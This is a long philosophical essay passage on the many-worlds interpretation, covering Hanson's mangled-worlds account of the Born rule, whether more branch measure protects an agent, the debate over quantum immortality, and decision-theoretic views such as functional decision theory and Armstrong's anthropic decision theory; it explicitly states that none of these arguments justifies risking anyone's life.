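Hanson's proposal began as an attempt to explain the Born rule (the squared-amplitude rule). Vaidman adds this rule to the many-worlds interpretation as a postulate about what observers should expect. Hanson objects that a theory with a single deterministic law does not allow a separate choice of probability rule. He argues that the probability of a result should be the fraction of worlds in which observers see it.

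Counting every world equally gives the wrong frequencies for measurement results. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 measurements, each with a 70 per cent chance of "up" according to the Born rule. There is one world for each sequence of results, and about 3,400 times as many sequences have 50 ups as have 70. Most of the experimenter's successors therefore see about half ups, while real experimenters see about 70 per cent. Everett's answer was that the total measure of worlds with the wrong frequencies approaches zero as the number of measurements goes to infinity. Hanson (2001), in *When Worlds Collide*, replies that nobody makes infinitely many measurements, and that it isn't clear why observers in worlds with small measure shouldn't count, since they live out their lives like anyone else if the worlds separate perfectly.

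Some philosophers consider the number of branches meaningless because it has no exact definition. Hanson (2003), in a plainer account also called *When Worlds Collide*, compares this number to entropy, which also counts states and depends on how one divides them up. Thermodynamics still makes reliable predictions, and he argues that the prediction of equal frequencies is just as robust.

His solution is that worlds do not separate perfectly. When a measured object interacts with a large environment such as the surrounding air, the possible results quickly lose almost all their ability to interfere with one another, a process called decoherence. Physicists describe it with a density matrix, a table whose diagonal entries give the measure of each world and whose off-diagonal entries describe the remaining interference between each pair. Decoherence makes the off-diagonal entries very small,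 but generally not zero.

Suppose a large world's entry is 1, a small world's entry is δ², and ε is the degree of coherence that remains between them. The off-diagonal entry is then about εδ. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and δ is 10⁻³, the small world's entry is 10⁻⁶ and the off-diagonal entry is 10⁻¹³, which is negligible. If δ is 10⁻¹² instead, the small world's entry is 10⁻²⁴ and the off-diagonal entry is 10⁻²², a hundred times larger. Whenever δ is smaller than ε, the off-diagonal entry is larger than the small world's entry, and leakage from the large world affects what happens in the small world more than the small world's own state does. The large world is barely affected, because every outside influence on it is tiny compared with its own entry.

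Hanson thinks that this would "mangle" the small world. Its observers and records were not built to withstand such a disturbance, so they would either be destroyed or become like those of the large world. He has not worked out which would happen. McKee (2006), in *Is our universe about to be mangled?*, reports Hanson's suggestions that being mangled might resemble a sudden rise in temperature that boils everything, or a peaceful conversion into somebody with the large world's memories.

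Whether mangling ever occurs depends on how quickly coherence falls compared with how quickly the differences in size between worlds grow. Each split multiplies a world's measure by some fraction, so these differences grow as splits accumulate. Coherence falls exponentially at first. In several models in which an environment keeps measuring one property of a single particle, it eventually levels off above zero. Hanson conjectures that something similar happens in more realistic cases, where the environment measures many incompatible properties, or at least that coherence eventually falls more slowly than the differences in size grow. If he is right, there is a cutoff size below which worlds are almost certain to be mangled.

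### How counting the survivors could give the Born rule

A cutoff produces the right probabilities only if it is in the right place, which the distribution of world sizes determines. After 10,000 splits, each with one result of 75 per cent and one of 25 per cent, a typical world by count has had about 5,000 of the likelier results, but almost all the measure is in worlds that have had about 7,500. Each likely result in place of an unlikely one makes a world three times larger. The worlds that hold most of the measure are therefore about 3²⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹¹⁹³, times the size of the typical world, though they are a minute fraction of the total number.

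Hanson needs the cutoff to be much closer to the size of the worlds that hold most of the measure than to the size of the typical world. In that region, the number of worlds above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so half as many worlds exceed 2c as exceed c. Suppose that 1,000 worlds exceed the cutoff c, and that an experimenter in each sends a neutron through the 10/90 splitter. The heavier successor has 90 per cent of its parent's measure, so it stays above the cutoff if the parent was larger than c/0.9, as 900 of the parents were. The lighter successor has 10 per cent of its parent's measure, so it stays above the cutoff only if the parent was larger than 10c, as 100 were. The survivors are therefore 900 heavier successors and 100 lighter ones, the ratio the Born rule requires, even though each world counts equally.

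If the cutoff were near the typical world instead, the number of worlds would change so slowly with size that both results would have about the same number of survivors. The condition still allows a wide range of cutoffs. Hanson gives an example with 100 recorded measurements, each with a 70 per cent chance of "up", and 10,000 splits that nobody records. The cutoff could be anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 10¹⁸⁵, and most surviving observers would still have seen between 65 and 75 per cent ups.

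### What a larger branch would be worth

On this theory, a branch's size matters to everyone, not only to people who bet with supermen. Hanson told New Scientist that most universes are near or below the cutoff and that a larger universe could mangle ours at any moment. He added that there might be "a moment of pain before the end", though one could take comfort in knowing that other versions of oneself would go on.

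Whether a branch is mangled depends on its own size, not on the person's total measure across all their branches. If a branch of size 8c splits evenly three times while the cutoff stays at c, all eight descendants are just at the cutoff. One more even split puts all the resulting branches below it, though the person's total measure hasn't changed. An agent who wanted to avoid mangling would therefore want its measure concentrated in a few large branches, not necessarily a larger total.

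There seems to be little the agent could do about this, and even less reason for it to act differently. If mangling reproduces the Born rule, the ordinary odds already include its effects. Someone who enters a quantum lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning has about one surviving winner for every million surviving losers. A person who knew nothing of Hanson's theory would treat the ticket the same way.

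The winner would also have no special cause for alarm afterwards. In the example of the 1,000 worlds, half of the 900 survivors on the heavier side are within a factor of two of the cutoff, and so are half of the 100 on the lighter side. Once mangling has removed the worlds below the cutoff, the worlds of those who saw the improbable result are, on average, as far above it as everyone else's. Vaidman, by contrast, holds that remembering an improbable result is precisely what gives a person reason not to bet with the superman.

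An agent might still try to reduce the rate of decoherence in its surroundings. Splitting makes worlds smaller, so worlds that split less often stay large for longer, and Hanson infers that almost all surviving worlds should have nearly the lowest possible rate of decoherence. However, much of the decoherence may come from sources such as the thermal radiation that fills the universe, which no agent could shut out of its whole world. Hanson also suggests that quantum error correction, a technique that protects information in quantum computers from small disturbances, might help computers and the people who observe them resist leakage from larger worlds. If so, an agent could become safer without gaining any measure.

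### Doubts about the cutoff

McKee reports that physicists who had studied the idea found it interesting but preliminary and probably flawed. Michael Weissman of the University of Illinois objected that the range of world sizes keeps growing, so the cutoff would have to move in step with it to keep producing the Born rule. He saw no real reason to expect such fine-tuning. Hanson argues that it is "not crazy" to expect the cutoff to be near the worlds that hold most of the measure, because the measure of other worlds does the mangling. *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics* (Hanson 2003) solves a model in which worlds multiply, drift in size and disappear at a boundary, and the model reproduces the Born rule closely but not exactly. This partly answers Weissman, but the model assumes that small worlds get mangled, which is the part that most needs support.

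David Wallace, who helped develop the decision-theoretic derivation of the Born rule, told New Scientist that Hanson's approach seems to handle only long sequences of results, and does not explain why it is better right now to bet on a likely result than on an unlikely one. The example of the 1,000 worlds does contain a single measurement, and its survivors divide 900 to 100. But the person about to bet has successors on both sides, and can use the count as a guide only if they already think that each survivor deserves equal weight and the mangled ones deserve none. Also, if mangling takes a long time, an observer in a small world may collect and enjoy their winnings well before it happens.

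Hanson adds that the theory needs mangling to be fairly sudden and irreversible, because nobody sees a partly mangled world or finds records of a past mangling. The results also depend on which worlds can mangle each other. If any world can affect any other, the relevant splits go back to the beginning of the universe and may number 10²⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰, so agreement with the Born rule should be practically exact. If mangling occurs mainly between worlds with a recent common ancestor, far fewer worlds are involved, and experiments might show small departures from the rule.

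A more basic objection appeared in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay defending the many-worlds interpretation, *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (2008). The commenter proposed tossing a quantum coin that gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. After each toss, the experimenter sends the result to many secure storage facilities and waits until they have all confirmed it. After 100 tosses, there are about 400,000 times as many worlds with 50 zeros as with 25, but each world with 50 zeros has about a trillionth of the measure of a world with 25. Hanson's theory of mangled worlds needs larger worlds to mangle the ones with 50 zeros. But each of these now differs from every larger world in the positions of an enormous number of particles, and the commenter could not see which larger world would be close enough to interfere. If none is, the experiment should produce a clear violation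 of the Born rule. The commenter doubted that it would, and concluded that Hanson's theory was wrong.

Someone, evidently Hanson because the next commenter calls him Robin, replied that such facilities are "not at all secure" against mangling, though quantum error correction might do better. The commenter asked why they would not be secure if they simply wrote the results in big letters on blackboards. Another participant answered that whatever makes a world more distant from the others also tends to make it smaller and more vulnerable. This participant added that the worlds that mangle it need not be close, because together they are so much larger that even a tiny stray flow is enough. The commenter replied that writing on a blackboard moves a world further from the rest but does not reduce its squared amplitude at all.

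The objector seems right about the blackboards. Copying an existing result doesn't require another split between different results, so it need not reduce the world's measure, but it does reduce coherence. In the simplest model, each particle that carries a trace of the result does so independently, and the remaining coherence is the product of one factor per particle. If each particle's two possible states overlap by 99 per cent, 10,000 particles reduce ε to about 10⁻⁴⁴, and a chalk mark contains vastly more particles than that. Coherence in this model falls exponentially with the number of particles that carry a record, while on Hanson's figures the typical ratio between world sizes grows only as the exponential of the square root of the number of splits. Small worlds would therefore easily avoid being mangled by larger ones.

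Hanson's case therefore requires coherence to stop falling at some point, however many particles carry the record. Coherence does level off in the models he cites, but they describe a single simple particle, and a laboratory full of blackboards may behave differently. He notes that calculations about familiar quantum systems could settle the matter without new experiments, and accepts that his predictions "may well turn out to be false". Until such calculations support the cutoff, mangling gives an agent only a speculative reason to care about the size of its branch.

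## Whether more measure protects against catastrophe

Unlike mangling, most catastrophes would not depend on the size of a branch. An asteroid is no more likely to strike on a small branch than on a large one. Even so, an agent present in more of reality seems harder to wipe out, much as a company with offices in twenty cities is safer from earthquakes than one with a single office.

The company is safer because its offices are far apart. If all twenty were in one building, a disaster that destroyed the building would destroy them all, and one office twenty times the size would be no safer than a small one. Likewise, an agent with more measure is safer only if the additional measure faces separate risks.

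Suppose a quantum event determines whether an asteroid hits the Earth, and it hits on 10 per cent of an agent's measure. The agent loses a tenth of its measure whether it starts with 0.5 and keeps 0.45 or starts with 0.0005 and keeps 0.00045.

Copies are different if their risks are independent. If three copies each have an independent 10 per cent risk of death, the probability that all three die is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If all three live in the same building and the only risk is that it collapses, that probability is 10 per cent. The expected loss is 0.3 of a copy in both cases, so spreading the risk makes it less likely that all three die but doesn't reduce the average number of deaths.

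Even a small shared risk limits this protection. Suppose each copy still has a total risk of 10 per cent, but there is a 4 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill all three. The chance of losing everyone is then slightly over 4 per cent, and adding more copies exposed to the same disaster could not bring it below 4 per cent.

Quantum branching automatically spreads some risks, because chance events turn out differently on different branches, but it cannot spread a risk that depends on a fact all the branches share. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller and Turchin describe a sleeper who guesses the tenth digit of π without knowing it. While they sleep, someone tosses seven quantum coins, and the sleeper survives only if the guess was right or all seven coins land heads. All seven land heads on 1/128 of the sleeper's measure, so the sleeper survives there whatever the guess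 was. But π has the same tenth digit on every branch, so if the guess was wrong, the sleeper dies on the other 127/128, however much measure they had.

### What the agent wants to preserve

Under many-worlds theories, more measure does not help an agent that only wants at least one of its instances to survive. Almost any disaster leaves a few branches on which some improbable series of events saves the agent. These branches may have a measure of a billionth or less, but they exist however much measure the agent had before the disaster.

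An agent may instead care about its instances in proportion to their measure. It then has a strong reason to avoid the asteroid, but the asteroid destroys the same fraction of its measure however much it has. The larger agent in the example has a thousand times as much measure left afterwards, but it also had a thousand times as much before. If it values having more left, that is because it wants to exist more, not because its higher measure made it safer.

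### Floors and finite numbers

A higher measure would protect an agent if existence failed below some minimum measure. Hanson's cutoff would set such a minimum for individual branches. Suppose instead that the minimum applies to a person's total measure, and that someone with a 2 per cent risk of death each year starts with twice the minimum. They would reach it after about 34 years, and each further doubling of their starting measure would add another 34. Someone who starts with a thousand times the minimum would have about 340 years. Halving their yearly risk would add about 340 more, while doubling their measure would add only 34. Even if there is a minimum, ordinary caution can therefore help much more than additional measure. Nothing in the Schrödinger equation suggests such a minimum, because the equation applies in the same way to states of large and small amplitude.

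Measure would matter more directly if wave functions collapsed, but only very rarely. In the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory, they collapse at random, normally so often that large objects never divide into lasting branches. If collapses were rare enough, branches with people on them would form, and a later collapse would destroy most of those branches. Each branch's chance of surviving would be its share of the total squared amplitude, so a person alive on 90 per cent of the measure would have a 90 per cent chance of being alive afterwards. A larger share would therefore make them safer. However, the fact that people are still here is evidence against such collapses.

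The result also changes when the number of instances is finite. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, imagines a classical universe so large that many planets have identical copies of the same person. Suppose there are a million copies, and each of a series of dangers independently kills half of those remaining. After twenty dangers, about one copy is left on average, and there is a 39 per cent chance that none is. With ten million copies, at least one would almost certainly still be alive, although three or four more dangers would reduce that group to about one on average too. Having more copies does protect in this case, but the protection comes from their being exposed to danger separately, and it would exist even if the many-worlds interpretation were false.

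### The claim that one should expect to survive

The commenter who considered safety a weak motive was less certain about quantum immortality, and named it as the main way being more real might still be useful. Quantum immortality is the idea that, if many worlds exist, people should expect, from their own point of view, to survive every danger. It extends quantum suicide, a thought experiment that the physicist Max Tegmark publicised in the late 1990s. In the experiment, a device kills an experimenter instantly on one of two equal branches and does nothing on the other. An onlooker has two successors, one of whom sees the experimenter die. The experimenter has only one successor, who is unharmed. Tegmark concluded that the experimenter should be certain of experiencing survival.

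The philosopher David Lewis argued for the same inference in a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", although he rejected the many-worlds interpretation. The cat is in a box where a quantum event kills it on some branches and spares it on others. According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, Lewis held that it makes no sense to expect the experience of being dead, because there is no such experience. The cat should therefore ignore the branches on which it dies and divide its expectations among the rest.

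Lewis had believed something like this since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but actually duplicated its customers and killed the originals. He wrote in a 1998 draft that this did not seem very nefarious to him, provided the original died without any unpleasantness. In a 2001 letter he wrote, "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?"

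If Lewis is right, more measure does not make survival more likely, because one surviving branch of any size is enough. Quantum immortality would weaken the safety motive. The relative measures of the surviving branches would still matter, because survivors can be in very different conditions. Suppose a danger kills someone on 90 per cent of their measure, injures them on 9 per cent and leaves them unharmed on 1 per cent. On Lewis's view, they should expect to survive, but with a 90 per cent chance of injury. After three such dangers, only about a thousandth of the surviving measure would belong to versions of them who had escaped injury every time.

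Lewis worried that, if this applies to all causes of death, people should expect to live forever in an increasingly damaged state that barely sustains life. He called this corollary terrifying and regarded it as a reason to wish the many-worlds interpretation were false, which is not a reason to believe it is false. Aranyosi (2012) disputes the corollary in *Should we fear quantum torment?*. He argues that someone who counts only the branches on which they are conscious may expect either never to become very ill or to spend almost all of an endless life unconscious. He finds this reassuring, although being unconscious for almost all of an endless life is little better than death.

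### Papineau's objection

A different philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, used a similar case to argue that many-worlds theories give absurd advice. Someone invites you to join the cat in its box for an hour, with a 50 per cent chance of death. If you refuse, you risk an unpleasant but non-lethal punishment. Lewis argued that these theories imply you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed.

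David Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), replies that this depends on a premise about value that nobody has to accept. Peter Lewis's premise is that you should weigh only the outcomes your successors will experience. The alternative is to weigh all outcomes, including those where you have no successor. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 100, a life with the punishment 60 and death 0, and that refusing brings a 50 per cent chance of punishment while getting in brings a 50 per cent chance of death. Refusing is then worth 80 under either premise. Getting in is worth 100 if only successors count, but 50 if death counts as well.

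Papineau finds no reason to prefer Peter Lewis's premise. He considers the argument that only experiences have value and death involves none, but replies that a person can reasonably want their secret garden to flourish after they die, even if no one will ever see it. More importantly, if an outcome is valuable because it contains your future experiences, an outcome without them is worth less. And if death counted for nothing, nobody would have a selfish reason to fear a 50 per cent risk of it, even if there were only one world.

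Another possible reason concerns probability. After the hour, your survivor will be certain of having survived, and Peter Lewis assigns you that certainty before you get in. Papineau calls this "premature renormalization" because when you decide, half of the future measure still leads to your death.

The sleeper who guesses a digit of π before falling asleep has a 10 per cent chance of being right. A survivor should be about 93 per cent confident of having guessed correctly, because in every hundred cases ten sleepers survive after a right guess, while on average fewer than one survives after a wrong guess followed by seven heads. If the sleeper is certain to survive and adopts the survivor's confidence in advance, the sleeper should already be 93 per cent sure of a blind guess about mathematics. Miller and Turchin, who consider quantum immortality quite likely, admit that this seems nonsensical.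 They also describe a rival calculation in which a sleeper who guesses wrong survives anyway because the coins land heads, so the guess still has only a 10 per cent chance of being right.

Miller and Turchin ask the same question about artificial intelligence. People might survive because AI was never very dangerous, which would be true on every branch, or because humanity got lucky on a few. They suggest that present events that make survival more likely, such as a war over Taiwan that would slow chip production, might be early signs of guaranteed survival, but concede that they have not proved this. On Papineau's premise there is nothing to explain, because the sleeper is 10 per cent confident before the night and 93 per cent confident after surviving it.

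Papineau does find one assumption that would support getting into the box, namely that conscious minds are needed to divide the future into branches. There might then be no branch on which you had died, and so nothing bad to weigh. But most versions of the theory explain branches by physical processes such as decoherence, which don't require anyone to be alive. The assumption would also imply, strangely, that an action likely to destroy all conscious life carried no danger.

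Papineau (2004) replies to David Lewis in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* and defends the many-worlds account of probability more generally. He sees no reason to change the usual rule when a life is at stake, so a person should expect a branch on which they die as strongly as an equally weighted branch on which they live. On this view, death is as bad as it is in a single world, but nobody has a reason to want more measure, because the probabilities still depend only on relative measure.

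### Mallah on losing measure

Mallah gives measure a larger role. He defines it as the amount of consciousness, analogous to the number of minds, and takes it to be proportional to squared amplitude. He defines the effective probability of an observation as the measure of those who make it divided by the total measure of observers. If a device kills someone in half of their measure, the survivors have a measure of 0.5 out of a remaining total of 0.5, so the effective probability of observing survival afterwards is 1. In Mallah's view, believers in quantum immortality focus on this probability and overlook the fall in total measure from 1 to 0.5. Measure and effective probability are easy to confuse because they are proportional when nobody dies and total measure stays constant.

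He supports this with a case in which the deaths take a few minutes. During that time some copies are unharmed and others are dying, and taking part was obviously a mistake. The survivors gain nothing when the others die, since no consciousness passes into them from the dead. They would be in the same physical condition if the deaths had been instant, so it is hard to see how the speed of the deaths could make the final situation good.

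Total measure could stay constant through a death only if the survivors' measure rose at that moment. In a reply to Papineau, the philosopher Paul Tappenden suggested that a person's expectations might stop following squared amplitudes when their life is at risk. Mallah answers that events on one branch do not physically affect the other branches, so they should not change the amount of consciousness there. He adds that if a single surviving branch had all the original measure, a harmless measurement would double the number of people, because it leaves people on both branches.

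His argument still needs a premise about what people want. He proposes multiplying each person's measure by their quality of life and summing over all branches, but he accepts that no utility function is simply incorrect. He says that many discussions with believers in quantum suicide convinced him that they really wanted more measure and had not understood that they would lose it. He asked them, for example, whether they would rather relive the same moments than die. These conversations were informal, and David Lewis seems to be a counterexample, since he knew that the other branch would end and said he did not need it.

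If Mallah is right about what most people want, they have a good reason to avoid losing measure. But under his formula, a large measure doesn't protect against danger, because a danger takes the same fraction of the value whatever the starting measure. The formula does imply that a good life is worth more with more measure, which is a reason to want measure for its own sake.

Mallah also argues that people's ordinary ages are evidence against immortality. If everyone lived for 8,000 years after a normal life of 80, only about 1 per cent of their moments would belong to the normal life, and with an endless afterlife the share would be zero. Someone who finds that they are 40 should therefore doubt that they are immortal. The argument is compatible with a few extremely old survivors, provided that their measure falls quickly enough. If the risk of death were a constant 2 per cent a year, a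 person alive today would have survivors in 1,000 years, but with only about two-billionths of today's measure. Weighted by measure, all the person's future years would add up to about 50 years at today's measure.

This argument is less persuasive than the one about lost measure because it treats a person's present moment as a random sample from their whole life. Even an immortal person would be 40 at some point. Mallah accepts that the reasoning would mislead anyone in that position, but replies that such people would be a negligible part of the total.

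### A recent defence of the survival view

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) argues that the two sides are answering different questions. One is what will happen in the future, and the usual quantum weights give the answer. The other is which future one should expect to find oneself in, which is a conditional question about whatever successors exist. The paper compares this second question to asking what kind of home one could provide if one had a child, where futures without a child are irrelevant even if they are likely. On this reading, the believer in immortality doesn't need to alter the quantum rule or claim that measure moves between branches.

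This answers the objection about physics but doesn't settle the decision. Someone choosing whether to have a child needs to consider the futures without one, and someone choosing whether to take a fatal risk presumably needs to consider the futures in which they die. The paper limits Peter Lewis's premise to value that comes from personal experience, and argues that no objective fact rules the premise out. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that many people find the prospect of suddenly ceasing to exist bad in itself, and that a survivor's existence does not compensate the versions who die. The paper accepts that someone can hold Carroll's view, but only by adding a claim about which desires are rational or by adopting a theory of personal identity that Carroll rejects.

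Its positive case is a story about fusion reactors that supply the whole world's energy. After the reactors have run for twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should have destroyed everything within minutes by setting off a change in the vacuum that spreads at the speed of light. People conclude that they are alive only because they are on the rare surviving branches. Some are terrified at first, but after decades of apparent safety most come to expect survival. The paper takes this as a sign that the survival view fits human psychology better.

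The story includes only people on branches where nothing went wrong. People who have won a long series of bets might also feel that they cannot lose, but the next player would be unwise to rely on their confidence. The paper replies to this objection that if there is no fact about what one should expect, then nobody in the story is mistaken. That may be so, but the measure is lost however calm they are, and anyone who cares about it would still want to turn the reactors off.

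The two sides also disagree about whether survival would be evidence for many worlds. Mallah imagines that 200 of 10 billion people take a 50 per cent risk of death, and about 100 survive. The survivors make up the same share of all observers whether there is one world or many, so he argues that their survival is not evidence for either. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that people who think a multiverse explains why the laws of nature permit life should also count survival as evidence for many worlds. Even if survival is evidence, Mallah points out, one more attempt would halve the survivor's measure again.

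### Real dangers

None of these arguments gives anyone a reason to risk their own life or another person's. They concern a theory that may be false, and many of its supporters deny that it has this consequence. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* limits its case to idealised deaths in which no time passes between branching and death. In an ordinary illness or accident, some branches contain a person who is still alive but going to die, and many survivors are injured. In both cases, other people lose someone they love on the branches where the death happens.

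Tegmark never thought the argument made people immortal, because dying is usually a gradual loss of awareness. He later also gave up the claim about quantum suicide, and now thinks the experimenter should expect only the normal chance of survival. Mallah wrote his paper partly because he knew of people who had considered acting on the idea, and he warned that the same reasoning could seem to excuse killing others. He regards death in half of a person's measure as "equivalent to a 50% chance of death" for all practical purposes.

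## Whether more measure gets an agent's values pursued harder

An agent might want more measure because it could then promote its values in more of reality. Suppose someone wants forests to recover and plants trees in every branch where that person is alive. If those branches have twice the measure, twice as much of reality gets new trees. This seems to be what the LessWrong commenter meant by having one's values "optimized harder".

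The argument leaves out what would happen in those places without the agent. If a neighbour who also loves forests would have planted the trees anyway, the agent's presence adds little. The argument also depends on the agent having influence wherever it exists. A person who is in prison across nine tenths of their measure exists there as fully as anywhere else, but plants no trees there.

### Shared and individual values

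In the discussion of *Are You More Real If You're Really Forgetful*, the commenter bases their own objection on the U + αᵢ model, in which all instances share U and each has its own αᵢ. Some instances are more sociable and others more cynical, and they might not agree completely even after long reflection.

On this model, an instance that forgets its past to become "more real" deletes part of its αᵢ. Someone who forgets the horrors of a war may also lose a particular determination to prevent wars like it. What remains is U, which every instance was already pursuing. The commenter accepts that if people in many universes delete the same memory at 7:59 one morning, the resulting algorithm exists in more universes. But the commenter doubts that this achieves much, because the instances already shared the parts that matter for their decisions.

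Forgetting could still help U a little. If an instance spends a tenth of its time on its individual projects, forgetting them might free that time for the shared ones. But the agent deciding whether to forget wants U + αᵢ, not just U, so it has to count the abandoned projects as a loss.

### A thousand voters

The commenter compares the instances to voters. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky imagines an election in which Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. Under causal decision theory, another Kang supporter holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so voting would only raise Kang's total to 50,221. Under functional decision theory, the supporter treats the behaviour of similar people as varying with their own choice. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, summarises it as choosing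 the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

Suppose that a thousand Kang supporters are still at home and all decide in the same way whether to vote. Their shared reasoning controls a thousand votes, enough for Kang to win by 51,220 to 50,833. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count the ability to form such coalitions as an advantage of the theory. The thousand supporters have different memories, but if those memories don't affect whether they vote, erasing the memories adds no votes.

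Erasing a memory adds votes only if the memory was keeping someone at home. If 400 of the thousand remember queuing in the rain at the last election and refuse to do it again, only 600 vote, and Kang loses by 13. Kang would win if the 400 forgot the queue, but also if they remembered it and voted anyway. Other memories bring people to the polls, such as memories of a grandmother who campaigned for the right to vote, and erasing those would lose Kang votes.

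Real voters are much less alike than these. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that the more similar other voters are to the agent, the more likely their choices are to shift with the agent's. But nobody has a general way to measure the relevant similarity. Soares and Ben Levinstein acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of functional decision theory needs a notion of similarity, as well as an account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it logically cannot give. The theory has also met resistance in academic philosophy. A referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks their account is wrong.

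Evidential decision theory supports voting for a similar reason, since a person's choice is evidence of what similar people will do. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that the theory can also support bizarre reasoning against voting. A selfish voter may think that their decision indicates whether other conscientious people will vote, but not whether anyone else will. If most conscientious people support the other candidate, deciding to vote is bad news, and evidential decision theory may recommend staying at home even if voting is almost no trouble.

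These doubts only slightly weaken the commenter's argument about U. Even if the instances decided completely independently, each would still pursue U because it wants U. By the voting analogy, the instances can also coordinate without first becoming identical.

### Why a larger measure leaves choices unchanged

Suppose an agent's instances have measures m₁, m₂ and so on, and that option a gives instance i a result worth uᵢ(a). The usual rule assigns the option the value

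V(a) = m₁u₁(a) + m₂u₂(a) + …

Multiplying every measure by a positive number c multiplies V(a) by c for every option a, so the best option stays the best. For example, if an agent loses 9 in comfort from a day of planting and gains 12 in trees, planting is better than not planting at any positive measure.

In that sense, an agent with more measure does not pursue its values harder. It makes the same choices and accepts the same sacrifices, but they have a larger total effect. Measure can change a choice only when the options affect how much measure different instances or agents have, or when agents can trade what they control.

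The rule also assumes that value is proportional to measure. One reply in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to add up the value of its copies. An agent that values each additional copy less than the last has less to gain from more measure.

### What it is worth to displace a near-copy

An agent that can move measure to itself has to consider who would otherwise have it. With invented numbers, suppose that one instance achieves 100 by its own standards wherever it exists. Its near-copies share U but differ in αᵢ, so they achieve 99 by that instance's standards. If 0.1 of measure moves from the near-copies to the instance, it gains only

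0.1 × (100 − 99) = 0.1

The instance might obtain the extra measure by forgetting, if one accepts that forgetting can increase measure. But forgetting αᵢ may lower what the instance achieves by up to 1 on all the measure it already has. If that measure is 0.4, the loss could be 0.4, four times the gain. If the instance forgets everything that distinguishes it, it also achieves only 99 on the new measure, so the gain disappears.

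A partial loss of memory might be worthwhile. Suppose forgetting lowers the instance's achievement from 100 to 100 − c. It gains 0.1 × (1 − c) on the new measure and loses 0.4 × c on the old, for a net gain of 0.1 − 0.5c. This is positive only if c is below 0.2, so the instance must keep more than four fifths of what makes its results better than those of its near-copies. An instance that already has more measure must keep more of its individual values for the trade to be worthwhile.

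The gain is much larger if the measure comes from agents with opposed values. If their actions produce −50 by the instance's standards, displacing them from 0.1 of measure gains 0.1 × 150 = 15, which is 150 times the gain from displacing near-copies. This gives an agent a strong reason to want control of more measure, but it can't get that control by forgetting, because losing its own memories doesn't change its opponents' values.

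An agent can influence how much of its own branch's future measure each competing side will control, but it cannot take over branches that already exist elsewhere. If a campaigner's work means that their party wins on 60 per cent of the future measure instead of 50, their values prevail on an additional tenth of it. In a single-world theory, the same work would raise the party's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, and the reason to campaign would be the same.

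### When the number of copies sets the stakes

An agent's choices can also depend on its number of instances if that number differs between possible outcomes. Armstrong works this out for the Sleeping Beauty case in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the problem is to find the most she should pay for it.

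She cannot tell one awakening from another, so she will make the same decision at each. Suppose she pays £x. If she is a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of all her instances, she counts the gain on tails twice:

½ × [2(1 − x) − x] = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive as long as x is less than 2/3, so she should buy for anything under 67 pence. If she is an average utilitarian, who averages welfare over her instances, the second awakening makes no difference:

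½ × [(1 − x) − x] = ½ − x

She should then pay no more than 50 pence. The two Beauties agree about the coin and everything that will happen, but they value the second instance differently.

Under average utilitarianism, the highest price Beauty should pay depends on how many other people she cares about. It is about 57 pence with one other person and about 64 with eight, and it approaches the total utilitarian's 67 as the population grows. A selfish Beauty's highest price also depends on what she counts as herself. She should pay up to 67 pence if she cares only about one continuous body, but up to 50 if she cares about whichever psychologically identical person exists after heads.

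The effect can be enormous. Nick Bostrom imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" in a universe that has either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. In Armstrong's simplest version, the smaller universe contains one copy of this philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion, and the physical evidence favours neither. A selfish philosopher bets on the larger universe at even odds, while a total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the larger universe is real, a trillion trillion copies each win the bet.

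This is the clearest case in which having more instances should affect what an agent does, but it gives only some agents a reason to want more instances. A total utilitarian whose instances each save one life does more good with a thousand instances than with one, but an average utilitarian may gain nothing. If Beauty woke twice after heads as well as after tails, the total utilitarian's limit would also be 50 pence, because doubling every payoff leaves the choice unchanged. The instances in this case are also copies rather than larger branches.

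Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical, using what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts the combinations of decisions that two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For exact copies, "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "We will choose opposite actions" is not, because copies who believe it still choose alike. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then chooses what is best given the linking.

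In one of Armstrong's examples, each Beauty wants to maximise the money for a common cause, but has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 pence. This taste is an individual value like αᵢ. Both buy below 67 pence and neither buys above 72 pence, whether or not they like the colour. Their tastes can lead them to different decisions only between those prices, so for most offers they could keep their tastes and still act together. A difference in basic aims is more serious. Armstrong argues that selfish and altruistic philosophers have no self-confirming linking, because they would reach different decisions even if they believed their decisions were linked.

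Armstrong claims only that agents who follow this decision theory can obtain certain gains, not that it is the ideal one. A causal decision theorist could object that Beauty's choice on Monday does not cause her choice on Tuesday. Even if Beauty accepts this objection, she could still want to commit herself on Sunday to the rule Armstrong recommends.

### Influence through a universal prior

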